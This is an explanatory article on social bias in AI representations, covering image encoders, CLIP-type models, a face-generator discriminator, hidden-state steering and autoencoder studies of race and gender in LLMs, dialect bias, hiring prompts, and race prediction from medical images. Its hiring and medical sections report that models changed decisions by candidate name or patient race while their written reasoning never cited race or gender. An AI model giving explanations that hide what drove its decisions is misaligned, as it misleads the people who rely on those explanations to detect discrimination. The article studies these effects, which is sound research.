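| Other people / Arab Muslims | Pleasant / unpleasant | 10 | 0.86* | 1.06* |

Eight of the fifteen human biases appeared in at least one model. One of the eight, for body weight, appeared only in iGPT, with an effect size (d) of 1.67. A second version of the weapons test gave much the same result as the one in the table. Tests for age, disability, sexuality and religion found nothing significant, but they used fewer than ten images per group.

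The models learned from the same photographs, but their associations differed considerably. SimCLRv2 linked flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness far more strongly than iGPT, yet it did not associate lighter skin with pleasantness more than darker skin. Steed and Caliskan suspect that training on colour-distorted and blurred images, as SimCLRv2 does, makes a model better at recognising objects and less sensitive to social patterns.

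The results also depend on the choice of pictures. With six images per group, both models placed Black people slightly closer to pleasant things, though not significantly. With 40 images per group, iGPT placed White people closer (d = 1.16). Six faces are clearly too few to represent a racial group. In the larger test, White women were closer to pleasant things than White men were (d = 0.79), but Black women and Black men did not differ significantly, a contrast that a test of gender alone would not have shown.

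The results also depend on the layer. Steed and Caliskan took iGPT's representations from a middle layer, where they are most useful for recognising objects. In the final layer, which predicts pixels, the difference between flowers and insects disappeared and the weapons test reversed (d = −1.64).

### CLIP and more recent encoders

CLIP learns from both pictures and captions, so researchers can measure directly how close a photograph of a person lies to a word. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues described single units in CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words, including some units for gender and age. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reports units for gender, age and seven racial groups in the image encoders of CLIP and of two models that answer questions about pictures, InternVL2 and LLaVA.

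The largest study of links with pleasantness, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), ran 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP-type models, using every combination of words and images. The results went in the same direction as human associations in 79 per cent of cases. The largest effects came from tests that compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, which by the study's description made up eight of the 26. If all of those went in the human direction, only about 69 per cent of the tests on social groups did, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

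The findings about race and age depended on the kind of input. When the tests paired images of people with images of pleasant things, White people were more strongly associated with pleasantness on average, as in iGPT's larger test. When the tests paired images of people with pleasant words, the average association reversed. Older people were more strongly associated with pleasantness than younger people in images, but less so in text. Women were generally more strongly associated with pleasantness than men. Ghate and colleagues had expected this from recent research on word vectors, although the earlier study had found no clear difference.

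The training data had the largest influence. Effect sizes were lowest for models trained on CC12M, whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word for a person, and about 0.6 higher for models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality. The number of parameters, the type of network and the size of the dataset made no significant difference, although Girrbach and colleagues cite two audits in which models trained on a larger version of LAION were more biased. Larger datasets usually differ in content too, so it is difficult to separate the effects of size and content.

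A few unusual faces can also create a difference between groups. To account for this, *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) compares the average similarity of each statement about domestic, technical or other work to male and female faces, then repeats the calculation with swapped gender labels to estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

Some of the older findings hold more consistently than others. Encoders still distinguish gender and race, and links between gender and kinds of work appear in word vectors, image models and text-image models. Links between race and pleasantness are less stable and may reverse depending on the model, the images chosen, or whether the test uses words or images.

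### A face generator's judge

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator scores how real an image looks. Training them requires no labels for race or gender. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) studied the discriminator of StyleGAN3, which was trained on photographs of faces from Flickr.

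They scored all of these training photographs. Raters perceived 74 of the 100 highest-scoring faces as white and none as Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest. Brighter photographs scored higher, although very bright ones were rare in the data. Pink hair was also rare in the data but common among the top-scoring photographs. The preference therefore doesn't simply follow how often a trait occurs in the training data.

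On 1,043 new photographs, white men with short hair received the highest scores and Black men with long hair the lowest. Hair length made little difference for white and Asian women. Grissom and colleagues found that neither brightness nor average colour fully explained the racial differences. However, they did not vary apparent race with everything else fixed, and they searched specifically for Black men with locs, so their comparison of hair length also involves differences in hairstyle.

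A low score means the discriminator rates a photograph as less real, not that it places the person near unpleasant things. During training, the generator learns to produce faces that score well, so the discriminator's preference could affect which faces it produces. The link may be weak, though, since earlier research found that the average StyleGAN face was a white woman's, not a short-haired white man's.

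### Association scores and behaviour

An association test measures distances between representations, and how those distances affect a system's behaviour depends on how the system uses them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of a program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. A review would get a higher rating with a European American name than with an African American one, because the program adds the name's association with pleasantness directly to the rating.

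Image search is a similar case, since CLIP-type systems rank pictures by their similarity to the query. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared association scores with search results and found that biases carried over into the results, although it does not claim to have fully established the cause. Some agreement is inevitable because the scores and the rankings depend on the same similarities.

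Other systems transform the representations before producing an output, so a test of the representations can miss what these systems do. iGPT's final layer showed hardly any of the human biases. But when Steed and Caliskan had the model complete cropped portraits of ten artificial faces, eight times each, it produced a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5 per cent of the completions for female faces and a suit or other work clothes in 42.5 per cent of those for male faces. The sample is small, but the difference is large.

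SteerViT, a model that highlights the part of a picture that matches a written prompt, provides a more controlled example. Its developers trained only the layers that connect an existing image encoder, DINOv2, to an existing text encoder. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) showed the model grids of four people who differed only in race or gender and recorded which person it highlighted most.

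SteerViT picked a woman only 15.4 per cent of the time when given the prompt "the person" and a grid of two women and two men. In the training captions, words such as "person" referred to a woman 37 per cent of the time, so the model amplified an existing imbalance. When all four people were women of different races, it picked the Black woman for "the man" in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Without a prompt, the image encoder favoured neither men nor Black women, although it encodes both gender and race.

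SteerViT picked the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often when given crime words than when given occupation words (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 17.2). On 1,026 real photographs, the difference was 2.6 points. In an association test on the text encoder, crime words were no closer to "Black" than occupation words were (d = −0.04). The words "criminal" and "thief" did not occur in SteerViT's training captions.

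Azizi and colleagues traced the effect to the last two of the six connecting layers. When only these two received the crime prompt and the first four received "the person", 93 per cent of the difference remained. The effect appeared in all seven released versions of SteerViT, including those built on the encoders MAE, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and ranged from 2.4 to 9.2 points. Four other models that locate people or objects from text did not show this effect of crime words on the same kind of images, so using an encoder that distinguishes race is not enough to produce it.

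## Gender and race inside large language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a representation of each token, called a hidden state. Each layer adds to the hidden states and can include information from earlier tokens in those of later ones. The hidden state of the last token in a loan application therefore combines information about the applicant's name, income and address. The model uses the last layer's version of that state to score every possible next token.

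Names carry information about gender and race because they appear in different contexts in the training text, as word vectors showed. Writing style is another cue, according to research by Yida Chen and colleagues and by Robin Staab and colleagues, cited in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The tone of a text can also reveal the race of the person it describes. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) lists studies in which doctors' notes about Black patients contained more signs of mistrust and more negative descriptions than notes about White patients.

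### Equal approvals and unequal hidden states

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two researchers at the Bank of England, tested whether a model that can infer race from a name also uses that inference. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

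Gemma 3 approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black-associated names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the White-associated name. The gap between the scores for "A" and "B", which measures how close a decision was, did not differ significantly between the two groups either. Approvals rose with credit scores, so the model was not answering at random.

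Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the hidden states at the last token. In every layer, they subtracted the mean hidden state for White-associated names from the mean for Black-associated names. The length of the resulting vector grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal through its layers and suppresses it at the end.

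These lengths exaggerate the growth, because the hidden state as a whole also gets longer. The difference was about 1 per cent of the length of a typical hidden state both at layer 24, where its length starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. Karvonen and Marks also note that Gemma 3's hidden states are exceptionally large. The drop in the last layer may occur because models of this type rescale the hidden state before they calculate the output.

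As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the comparison with two White-associated names in each pair, and again with two Black-associated names. The average difference was much smaller, even relative to the size of the hidden state, so changing one name for another is not enough to produce the original difference. But names are imperfect markers of race, so the direction may also represent other things.

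### Steering the mortgage decisions

The equal approval rates show that Gemma 3 hardly relied on the names in these prompts. Tripathy and Buckmann used steering to find out whether the difference between the groups could affect decisions at all. In one layer at a time, they changed the hidden state h to

h′ = h + αμ

where μ is the average difference in that layer and α is the strength of the push. A positive α moves an application towards the average for Black-associated names, and a negative one moves it towards the average for White-associated names. They used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names.

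| Names on the applications | Original decision | Steered towards | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated | Approved | Black average | Almost all, in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black-associated | Approved | White average | Few |
| White-associated | Denied | Black average | Few |
| Black-associated | Denied | White average | Few |

Steering in the early or late layers had little effect. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model, also approved both groups at equal rates, but the asymmetry was reversed. Steering changed its decisions mostly for applications with Black-associated names, and it worked in later layers.

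Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the asymmetry as a hidden directional bias, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. Gemma 3 denied almost three-quarters of the applications, and many of these may have been far from approval. A push that overturns a narrow approval would not overturn such a denial. This doesn't explain why a push towards the White average left approvals unchanged, so the direction still has some connection to the decision. The reversal in Qwen 2.5 makes it unlikely that both models learned the same stereotype about race and credit.

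### Whether strong steering is realistic

The almost complete reversal occurred at a steering strength of 40, and the weakest strength tested was 5. A strength of 1 would shift the model's hidden state for an application by the average difference between the two groups of names, which is roughly the effect of changing the name on the form. If that difference is about 1 per cent as long as the hidden state, a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40 per cent as long as the state, a larger change than any name would produce. Steering may therefore have put the model into states that it never reaches in normal use.

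This happened with Llama 3.1, a smaller open model from Meta. In the layers where steering had an effect, the model assigned less than half of its probability to "A" and "B" together, although the prompt allowed no other answer, so Tripathy and Buckmann do not count its changed decisions as evidence.

Gemma 3 did not break down in this way. The push towards the White average did not turn approvals into denials, as it should have if any large push had that effect. The placebo directions also changed far fewer decisions, but they were shorter, so the same strength produced a weaker push. Placebos of equal length would be a stricter test.

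The difference is much longer in layer 46 than in layer 24, so adding it at the same strength makes a much larger change. This complicates another of the study's results. When Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, a strength of 10 was enough to overturn all 32 approvals. They infer that the late layers still contain a signal relevant to the decision.

The steering results show that the direction is connected to the model's decision, but not that it influences ordinary decisions. The 1,500 pairs suggest that it has very little influence on those. Tripathy and Buckmann also found in adversarial tests that Gemma 3 could be made to approve fewer applicants with Black-associated names.

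### Looking for a single race feature

A direction calculated from two groups of names mixes everything that differs between them. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating such mixtures. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden state from a large collection of directions:

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each w is a direction and each z measures how strongly that direction is active. Training rewards an accurate copy of h but keeps most of the z values at zero, so each hidden state is built from relatively few directions. Training uses no labels. Researchers afterwards read the passages in which a direction is most active and give it a name, such as "references to African Americans".

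Tripathy and Buckmann applied autoencoders with about 16,000 directions to four layers of Gemma 3. They looked for directions whose activity differed between the two groups of names after accounting for credit score, income and the other details. The directions that differed most had no recognisable connection with race. Either the information about race is spread over many directions, or autoencoders of this size are too coarse to isolate it.

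Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, had more success with Gemma 2, the previous version. They used hospital discharge notes of patients who had reported their race as Black or White. Although only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race, the activity of a single direction predicted a patient's race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller of two models and 0.72 in the larger. The direction responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension. It also responded to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

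The two studies may have reached different results because they used different texts. Hospital notes contain words that name a race or are strongly associated with one, while the mortgage applications indicated race only through names. Ahsan and Wallace also used the highest activity anywhere in a note, whereas the mortgage study concentrated on the last token, where information about the name has already mixed with information from the rest of the text.

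Ahsan and Wallace next increased this direction's activity while the model judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Directions for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

These increases are probably larger than any in ordinary use, because Ahsan and Wallace chose a steering strength that produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. The prompt also required the model to state the patient's race first. After steering, the model often wrote "African American", so the rest of its answer could depend on those words as well as on the altered hidden state.

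Switching the direction off had clear effects when the models invented patients. The table gives the percentage of invented patients who were Black:

| Condition | Model | Unaltered | Told to avoid stereotypes | Direction switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Smaller | 88 | 64 | 46 |
| Gestational hypertension | Smaller | 85 | 71 | 52 |
| Uterine fibroids | Larger | 99 | 84 | 73 |

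The effect almost disappeared in more realistic tasks, such as finding evidence for a diagnosis in a real patient's notes or deciding on pain relief. Switching off all seven or nine directions related to race in these tasks changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9 per cent. Instructing the models to make no assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap in four of the five tasks. A direction with an obvious racial meaning can therefore reveal little about where a model's racial bias comes from. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more entangled with medical concepts in complex notes.

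### Judging people by dialect

Language models respond to dialect even when the text doesn't mention race. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. They had language models complete sentences of the form "A person who says [tweet] is …", using tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. The models gave more negative traits, including "dirty" and "lazy", to people who wrote in African American English. Using larger models or training on human feedback did not solve the problem.

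When Hofmann and colleagues mentioned African Americans directly, the models described them more positively. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in newer models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. This training may have contributed to the problem with dialect. The same article cites a finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during such training, were on average 4 per cent less accurate for texts in African American English and often preferred texts in other varieties of English.

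Dialect bias persists in more recent models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a Standard American English version that crowd workers wrote to express the same intent. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

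When the models rated one tweet at a time, they scored the standard versions better on almost every trait. Kondapally and colleagues measured the gap by dividing the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 for being articulate, a moderate effect, and below 0.2 for determination. When the models rated both versions together, most gaps widened, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by 52 per cent on average.

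Comparing two tweets with the same meaning draws attention to their one difference, so it may exaggerate the effect on real candidates, whose texts also differ in content. In addition, the standard versions are all rewrites of someone else's tweet, and the crowd workers who wrote them may have tidied the writing as well as changed the dialect. Neither problem would justify rating one version as less intelligent when both say the same thing.

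Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model when the two tweets were shown side by side, but slightly narrowed them for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 when tweets were shown singly. Kondapally and colleagues present the increase as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but their prompts named the dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues' prompts named Black people. A model may have learned to speak well of Black people without learning to treat a tweet labelled "AAVE" as equal to one in standard English.

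Training Llama 3.1 to give both versions the same rating helped only partly. With single tweets, the gaps shrank for about half of the traits but grew for others, including intelligence. In side-by-side comparisons, the gaps grew for most traits.

### Alignment training and awareness of race

After a model has learned to predict text, developers use alignment training to teach it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama 3 before and after this training. The researchers used explicit prompts to ask whether the model agreed with statements such as one linking "black" to "revolver", and implicit prompts to have it match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

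In the largest model tested, alignment reduced the rate of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. For implicit prompts, it raised the share of answers that matched "black" with the negative word, the guilty phrase or the weapon from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. Random matching would give 50 per cent.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colours and therefore didn't apply what it had learned about racial stereotypes. To test this in a smaller Llama 3 model, they copied the hidden states for these words into another prompt that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. The copied states shifted the aligned model's answer towards colour, whereas before alignment they had shifted it about equally towards race and colour. States copied from names associated with Black or White people shifted the aligned model's answer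 strongly towards race.

Replacing the model's hidden states for "black" and "white" with states from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the rate of biased matches from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. This replacement worked best in early layers. Training the model to interpret the two words as racial terms lowered the rate to about 42 per cent. The training also reduced explicit bias, although some versions made the model avoid answering more often.

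These interventions are good evidence that how the model interprets the words affects its matches. It is less clear whether the original matches reflect racial bias. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the large model still matched "black" with the negative option 93.6 per cent of the time. When names replaced the colour words, it matched the Black-associated names with the negative option only 38.5 per cent of the time, less often than the White-associated names. Much of the increase may therefore come from associations with the colour black, which has negative meanings in many English expressions. Sun and colleagues count a match as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard suits text that people will read, but a match that meets it is weak evidence of how a model would treat a Black applicant.

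Large language models can show less implicit bias when they reason before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91 per cent in some settings, though the effect varied between models and kinds of bias. A test that requires an immediate answer may therefore give a misleading picture of a model that normally reasons first.

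### Hiring decisions in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks tested how fair models remain when prompts contain more detail. They gave models real résumés of people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. All prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. In short prompts, the instruction worked, and the four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

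They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In the open model Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The models consistently preferred Black candidates to White ones and women to men, the reverse of the pattern in the field experiment with human employers from which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took the names for their study. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports a similar preference for women and people of colour over White men in another experiment that changed only names and pronouns.

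The gaps remained about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted language about diversity from the company descriptions, so that language does not seem to explain the preference. Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding made the gap disappear, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

In one test, changing the name on the résumé changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision for 63 résumés, and its written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them. Like the medical explanations in Ahsan and Wallace's study, this reasoning is an unreliable check for discrimination.

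Removing names from résumés would not prevent racial bias either. Karvonen and Marks anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either for a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or for Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

To reduce the gaps in the open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the hidden states. They found directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial prompts and changed every hidden state v to

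v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

where u is a direction of length 1 and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If the averages were 10 and 14, every state would get the value 12. Ordinary projection would set the value to 0, which may be far from anything the model normally produces. In Gemma 3, that simpler edit did so much damage that the model could no longer give valid answers.

The midpoint edit reduced all the racial and gender gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two sizes of Gemma 3. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, even though Karvonen and Marks had derived the direction from names. This suggests that the models were probably responding at least partly to race, although college affiliation also suggests prestige.

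This is stronger evidence of reliance than the mortgage experiment, because the edit places the hidden states between values that occur in normal use, and the gap it removes existed before the edit. It is less certain how well such edits carry over to new prompts. Karvonen and Marks cite a study in which Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan used a different method to remove race from two smaller models. This cut the bias by about half, but the edit worked poorly with other prompt templates.

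### A gender feature learned from pronouns

An autoencoder may not produce a direction for the property a researcher wants to study. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) describes a method that learns a chosen feature directly. It starts with sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best [blank] could," where the correct pronoun is "she". The method calculates one gradient for "she" and another for "he". Each gradient gives the change to every weight that would make the model more likely to choose that pronoun. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels most changes unrelated to gender.

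A small network then has to predict this difference from the gradient for the correct pronoun, passing all the information through a single number. Across seven language models with up to about 3 billion parameters, this number ended up near 1 for one gender and near −1 for the other. Its correlation with the correct gender was between 0.91 and 1.00. The number was usually close to 0 for words unrelated to gender, although the network had never trained on them.

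The second half of the network turns the number back into changes to the model's weights. Adding these changes alters the model permanently, whereas steering has to alter the hidden state every time the model runs. Combined with an older projection method, this approach gave better results against gender bias than the other methods Drechsel and Herbold compared.

The results for race show how much a feature depends on the examples that define it. Drechsel and Herbold trained one version of the feature to distinguish Black from White, using Wikipedia sentences that mentioned a racial group. When they tested it on sentences about Asian people, it often grouped those sentences with the Black examples. The feature therefore came closer to separating White from everyone else, which may reflect how often texts leave whiteness unmentioned. It also represents words about groups, so it may not respond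 in the same way to a person's name or dialect.

### Stereotypes in four languages

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compared where in a model stereotypes are easiest to detect with where they most affect its answers. The study used questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about six categories, including gender identity but not race. One question describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a taxi by phone, then asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. Without further information, the right answer is that it can't be determined. Llama 3.1 answered that it was the grandfather in every language except Turkish.

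In the three models tested, a linear probe best distinguished stereotyped answers from correct ones in the middle layers. The estimated influence on the output was greatest in the last layer, 36 to 53 per cent of the model's depth later. This late peak is partly expected, because the last layer feeds directly into the output. Still, the gap means the layer with the best probe score may be the wrong place to intervene.

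They also used autoencoders to find directions that responded differently to stereotyped and other answers. The directions for gender identity fell into recognisable groups, such as pronouns, words for women and men, and family roles. Switching off a direction could either reduce or increase bias. Only 6 to 18 per cent of the directions had similar effects across languages, and none did across social categories. A correction developed for gender in English may therefore fail in Spanish, and there is little reason to expect it to work for disability.

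### Suppressed bias or appropriate restraint

Many aligned models still encode gender and race even though they give equal answers in simple tests. Tripathy and Buckmann believe that alignment training suppresses a racial signal without eliminating it, so the bias could return. But a model might also represent race and rightly not use it in credit decisions. Being able to guess an applicant's race from a name does not by itself mean that a loan officer discriminates.

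The mortgage study can't show which description is right, because it has no usable comparison with the model before alignment. The earlier version of Gemma 3 approved every application regardless of credit risk, so nobody knows whether there was a racial bias to suppress. The adversarial results don't settle the question either, because any model that can tell which names are common among Black Americans could be pushed into treating people with those names differently, whether or not it had a dormant bias.

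The evidence for suppression is better for gender. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) used pictures of workers whose gender was unclear to test models that answer questions about images. The models internally associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, but some or most models called these workers male when forced to choose. The reverse, an association with men and a female answer, never occurred. The pattern existed before alignment, and alignment strengthened it. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude, in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, that training changes what models say more than what they encode.

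Gender stereotypes in a model's representations can still correlate with those in its answers after alignment. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared the two in three models and found the closest match, a correlation of 0.55, in the chat version of Llama 2, which had gone through alignment.

Representing these categories can also be useful. A model needs information about gender to choose the right pronoun, and it probably could not recognise a racist instruction without some representation of race. Ahsan and Wallace point out that forcing medical predictions to be independent of race could discard relevant clinical information. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, making race more prominent in the hidden states reduced biased answers.

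Judging whether a model shows appropriate restraint therefore requires testing its decisions across the range of prompts it will receive. Gemma 3 shows this restraint on the short mortgage applications. In the hiring tests, however, adding a company description made another version of Gemma 3 favour some candidates because of their race, so its restraint did not extend to ordinary changes in a prompt. Suppression of an old stereotype does not explain that result well, since the preference was the opposite of the traditional one. The dialect studies fit this explanation better, because the models speak favourably of Black people when a prompt names them but still give worse ratings to messages in African American English.

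## Why models can read race and sex from medical images

Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that neural networks can learn to predict a patient's race from many kinds of medical image. Radiologists widely assume that they cannot tell race from an X-ray, which contains none of the names, dialect or wording from which language models can infer it. Later studies have narrowed down the explanation but have not settled it.

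### Networks trained to predict race

Gichoya and colleagues used nine datasets in which patients reported their own race. The three largest contain chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients from Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. The others contain chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand. The researchers trained networks to predict race and tested them on other patients, from a different source where possible. The table gives AUROCs for the main type of network.

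| Type of image | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | not tested |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 or 0.92 | not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 | not tested |

The article gives two different figures for the neck and for the hand. The chest X-ray networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, while the other networks distinguished only Black and White patients. Hispanic patients are missing because the datasets recorded them inconsistently. The networks also scored high on images from other hospitals, so they did not simply learn the peculiarities of one hospital.

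### Body size, disease and bone density

To find the source of the signal, Gichoya and colleagues first measured how well other characteristics predict race without the image:

| Characteristic | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

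The researchers also held some of these characteristics constant. Among patients of similar body mass, the image networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, they scored 0.91 for Asian, 0.95 for Black and 0.94 for White patients. The researchers also tested bone density, a plausible explanation because Black patients have denser bones on average. The AUROC for Black patients stayed around 0.95 when they cut off the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, although this may have left some bone visible.

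A network trained on data with equal disease distributions reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and the smaller dataset might explain part of the drop, but disease may also contribute more than the other tests suggest.

These tests also don't rule out a combination of many weak signals. If the signals were independent and followed bell curves, about 24 of them, each as strong as the one in the last row of the table, would together match the image's AUROC of 0.97. That many could exist, because an X-ray shows the heart's size and shape, while a medical record may list only whether it is enlarged. Gichoya and colleagues state in their abstract that proxies do not explain the result, but the evidence better fits the concession in their discussion that a combination of features might be partly responsible.

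### Blurred, filtered and cropped images

The researchers next degraded the Boston X-rays. A high-pass filter keeps fine texture and removes broad shapes. The networks still predicted race well even when this filter had removed so much that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were looking at an X-ray. A low-pass filter does the opposite. With this filter, the networks' performance fell significantly only when the image was badly degraded.

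Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95. The AUROC fell at smaller sizes but was still better than chance at 4 × 4 pixels. Adding noise reduced it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

The signal was also spread across the image. When Gichoya and colleagues divided the X-ray into nine squares, removing any one of them made little difference to how well networks predicted race, and a single square was usually almost as good as the whole image. A marker in the corner therefore cannot explain the result. Networks did better with the lungs removed than with the lungs alone, but best with the whole image. An image reduced to sixteen pixels shows little more than which areas are light or dark, which is different information from fine texture, so the networks can probably draw on several signals.

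One cue to race may be the distribution of grey levels in an image. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) counted how many pixels had each shade of grey, which discards all shapes. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that these counts are enough to identify race. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify race from average tissue brightness, which gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Grey levels depend on the patient's tissue, the radiation dose and the machine's image processing, so the signal could come from the body or the equipment.

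### Networks trained to detect disease

All the networks described so far learned from race labels. Their scores show how much information about race the images contain, but a network trained for another purpose may pick up much less of it.

Sutariya and Petersen trained a DenseNet-121 network to detect diseases in the Boston X-rays, froze it, and trained a race classifier on its features. The classifier's AUROC was 0.64 on Boston patients and 0.62 on Stanford patients. Gichoya and colleagues had trained the same type of network to predict race from X-rays from the same hospital, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. The two studies' results are not strictly comparable, because Sutariya and Petersen included Hispanic patients and tested on a set with equal numbers of each disease in each group.

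An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, using 1,296 chest X-rays, predicted race with an AUROC of 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues treat this as conflicting with their own results, but they mention that Jabbour and colleagues retrained only the final layers of their network. That makes the experiment more like a probe than like training a whole network to predict race, so the two results may be compatible.

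Gichoya and colleagues conclude that medical models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different health outcomes, but their experiments did not test whether models do this.

### Changing the confounders in heart ultrasound

Confounders may explain most of the racial signal in heart ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues used 433,469 videos from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford. A network trained at Stanford predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93 there and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, it scored 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart scored only 0.54 to 0.60 for race.

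Duffy and colleagues then built datasets in which race and sex overlapped to a chosen degree:

- At 50 per cent, half of the White patients and half of the others were men.
- At 80 per cent, 80 per cent of the White patients were men, and 80 per cent of the others were women.
- At 100 per cent, all the White patients were men, and all the others were women.

They did the same with age, divided at 65. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 and rose with the overlap. When they instead predicted sex or age and varied the overlap with race, the AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. The race predictions depended heavily on sex and age, although networks can predict sex and age without relying on race.

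At 100 per cent, "White" and "male" apply to the same patients, so a network can score well on race by recognising sex, as long as the test patients are split in the same way. The experiment shows that a confounder can produce a high score for race, but not that sex does so in ordinary data. At Cedars-Sinai, men made up 58.5 per cent of White patients and 54.1 per cent of Black patients. Knowing a patient's sex would distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.5 + (0.585 − 0.541)/2 = 0.52.

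Disease is a more likely source. For example, records listed chronic kidney disease for 41 per cent of Black patients' scans and 25 per cent of White patients' scans. A simple model that used only such diagnoses distinguished White patients from others with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the model that used the videos.

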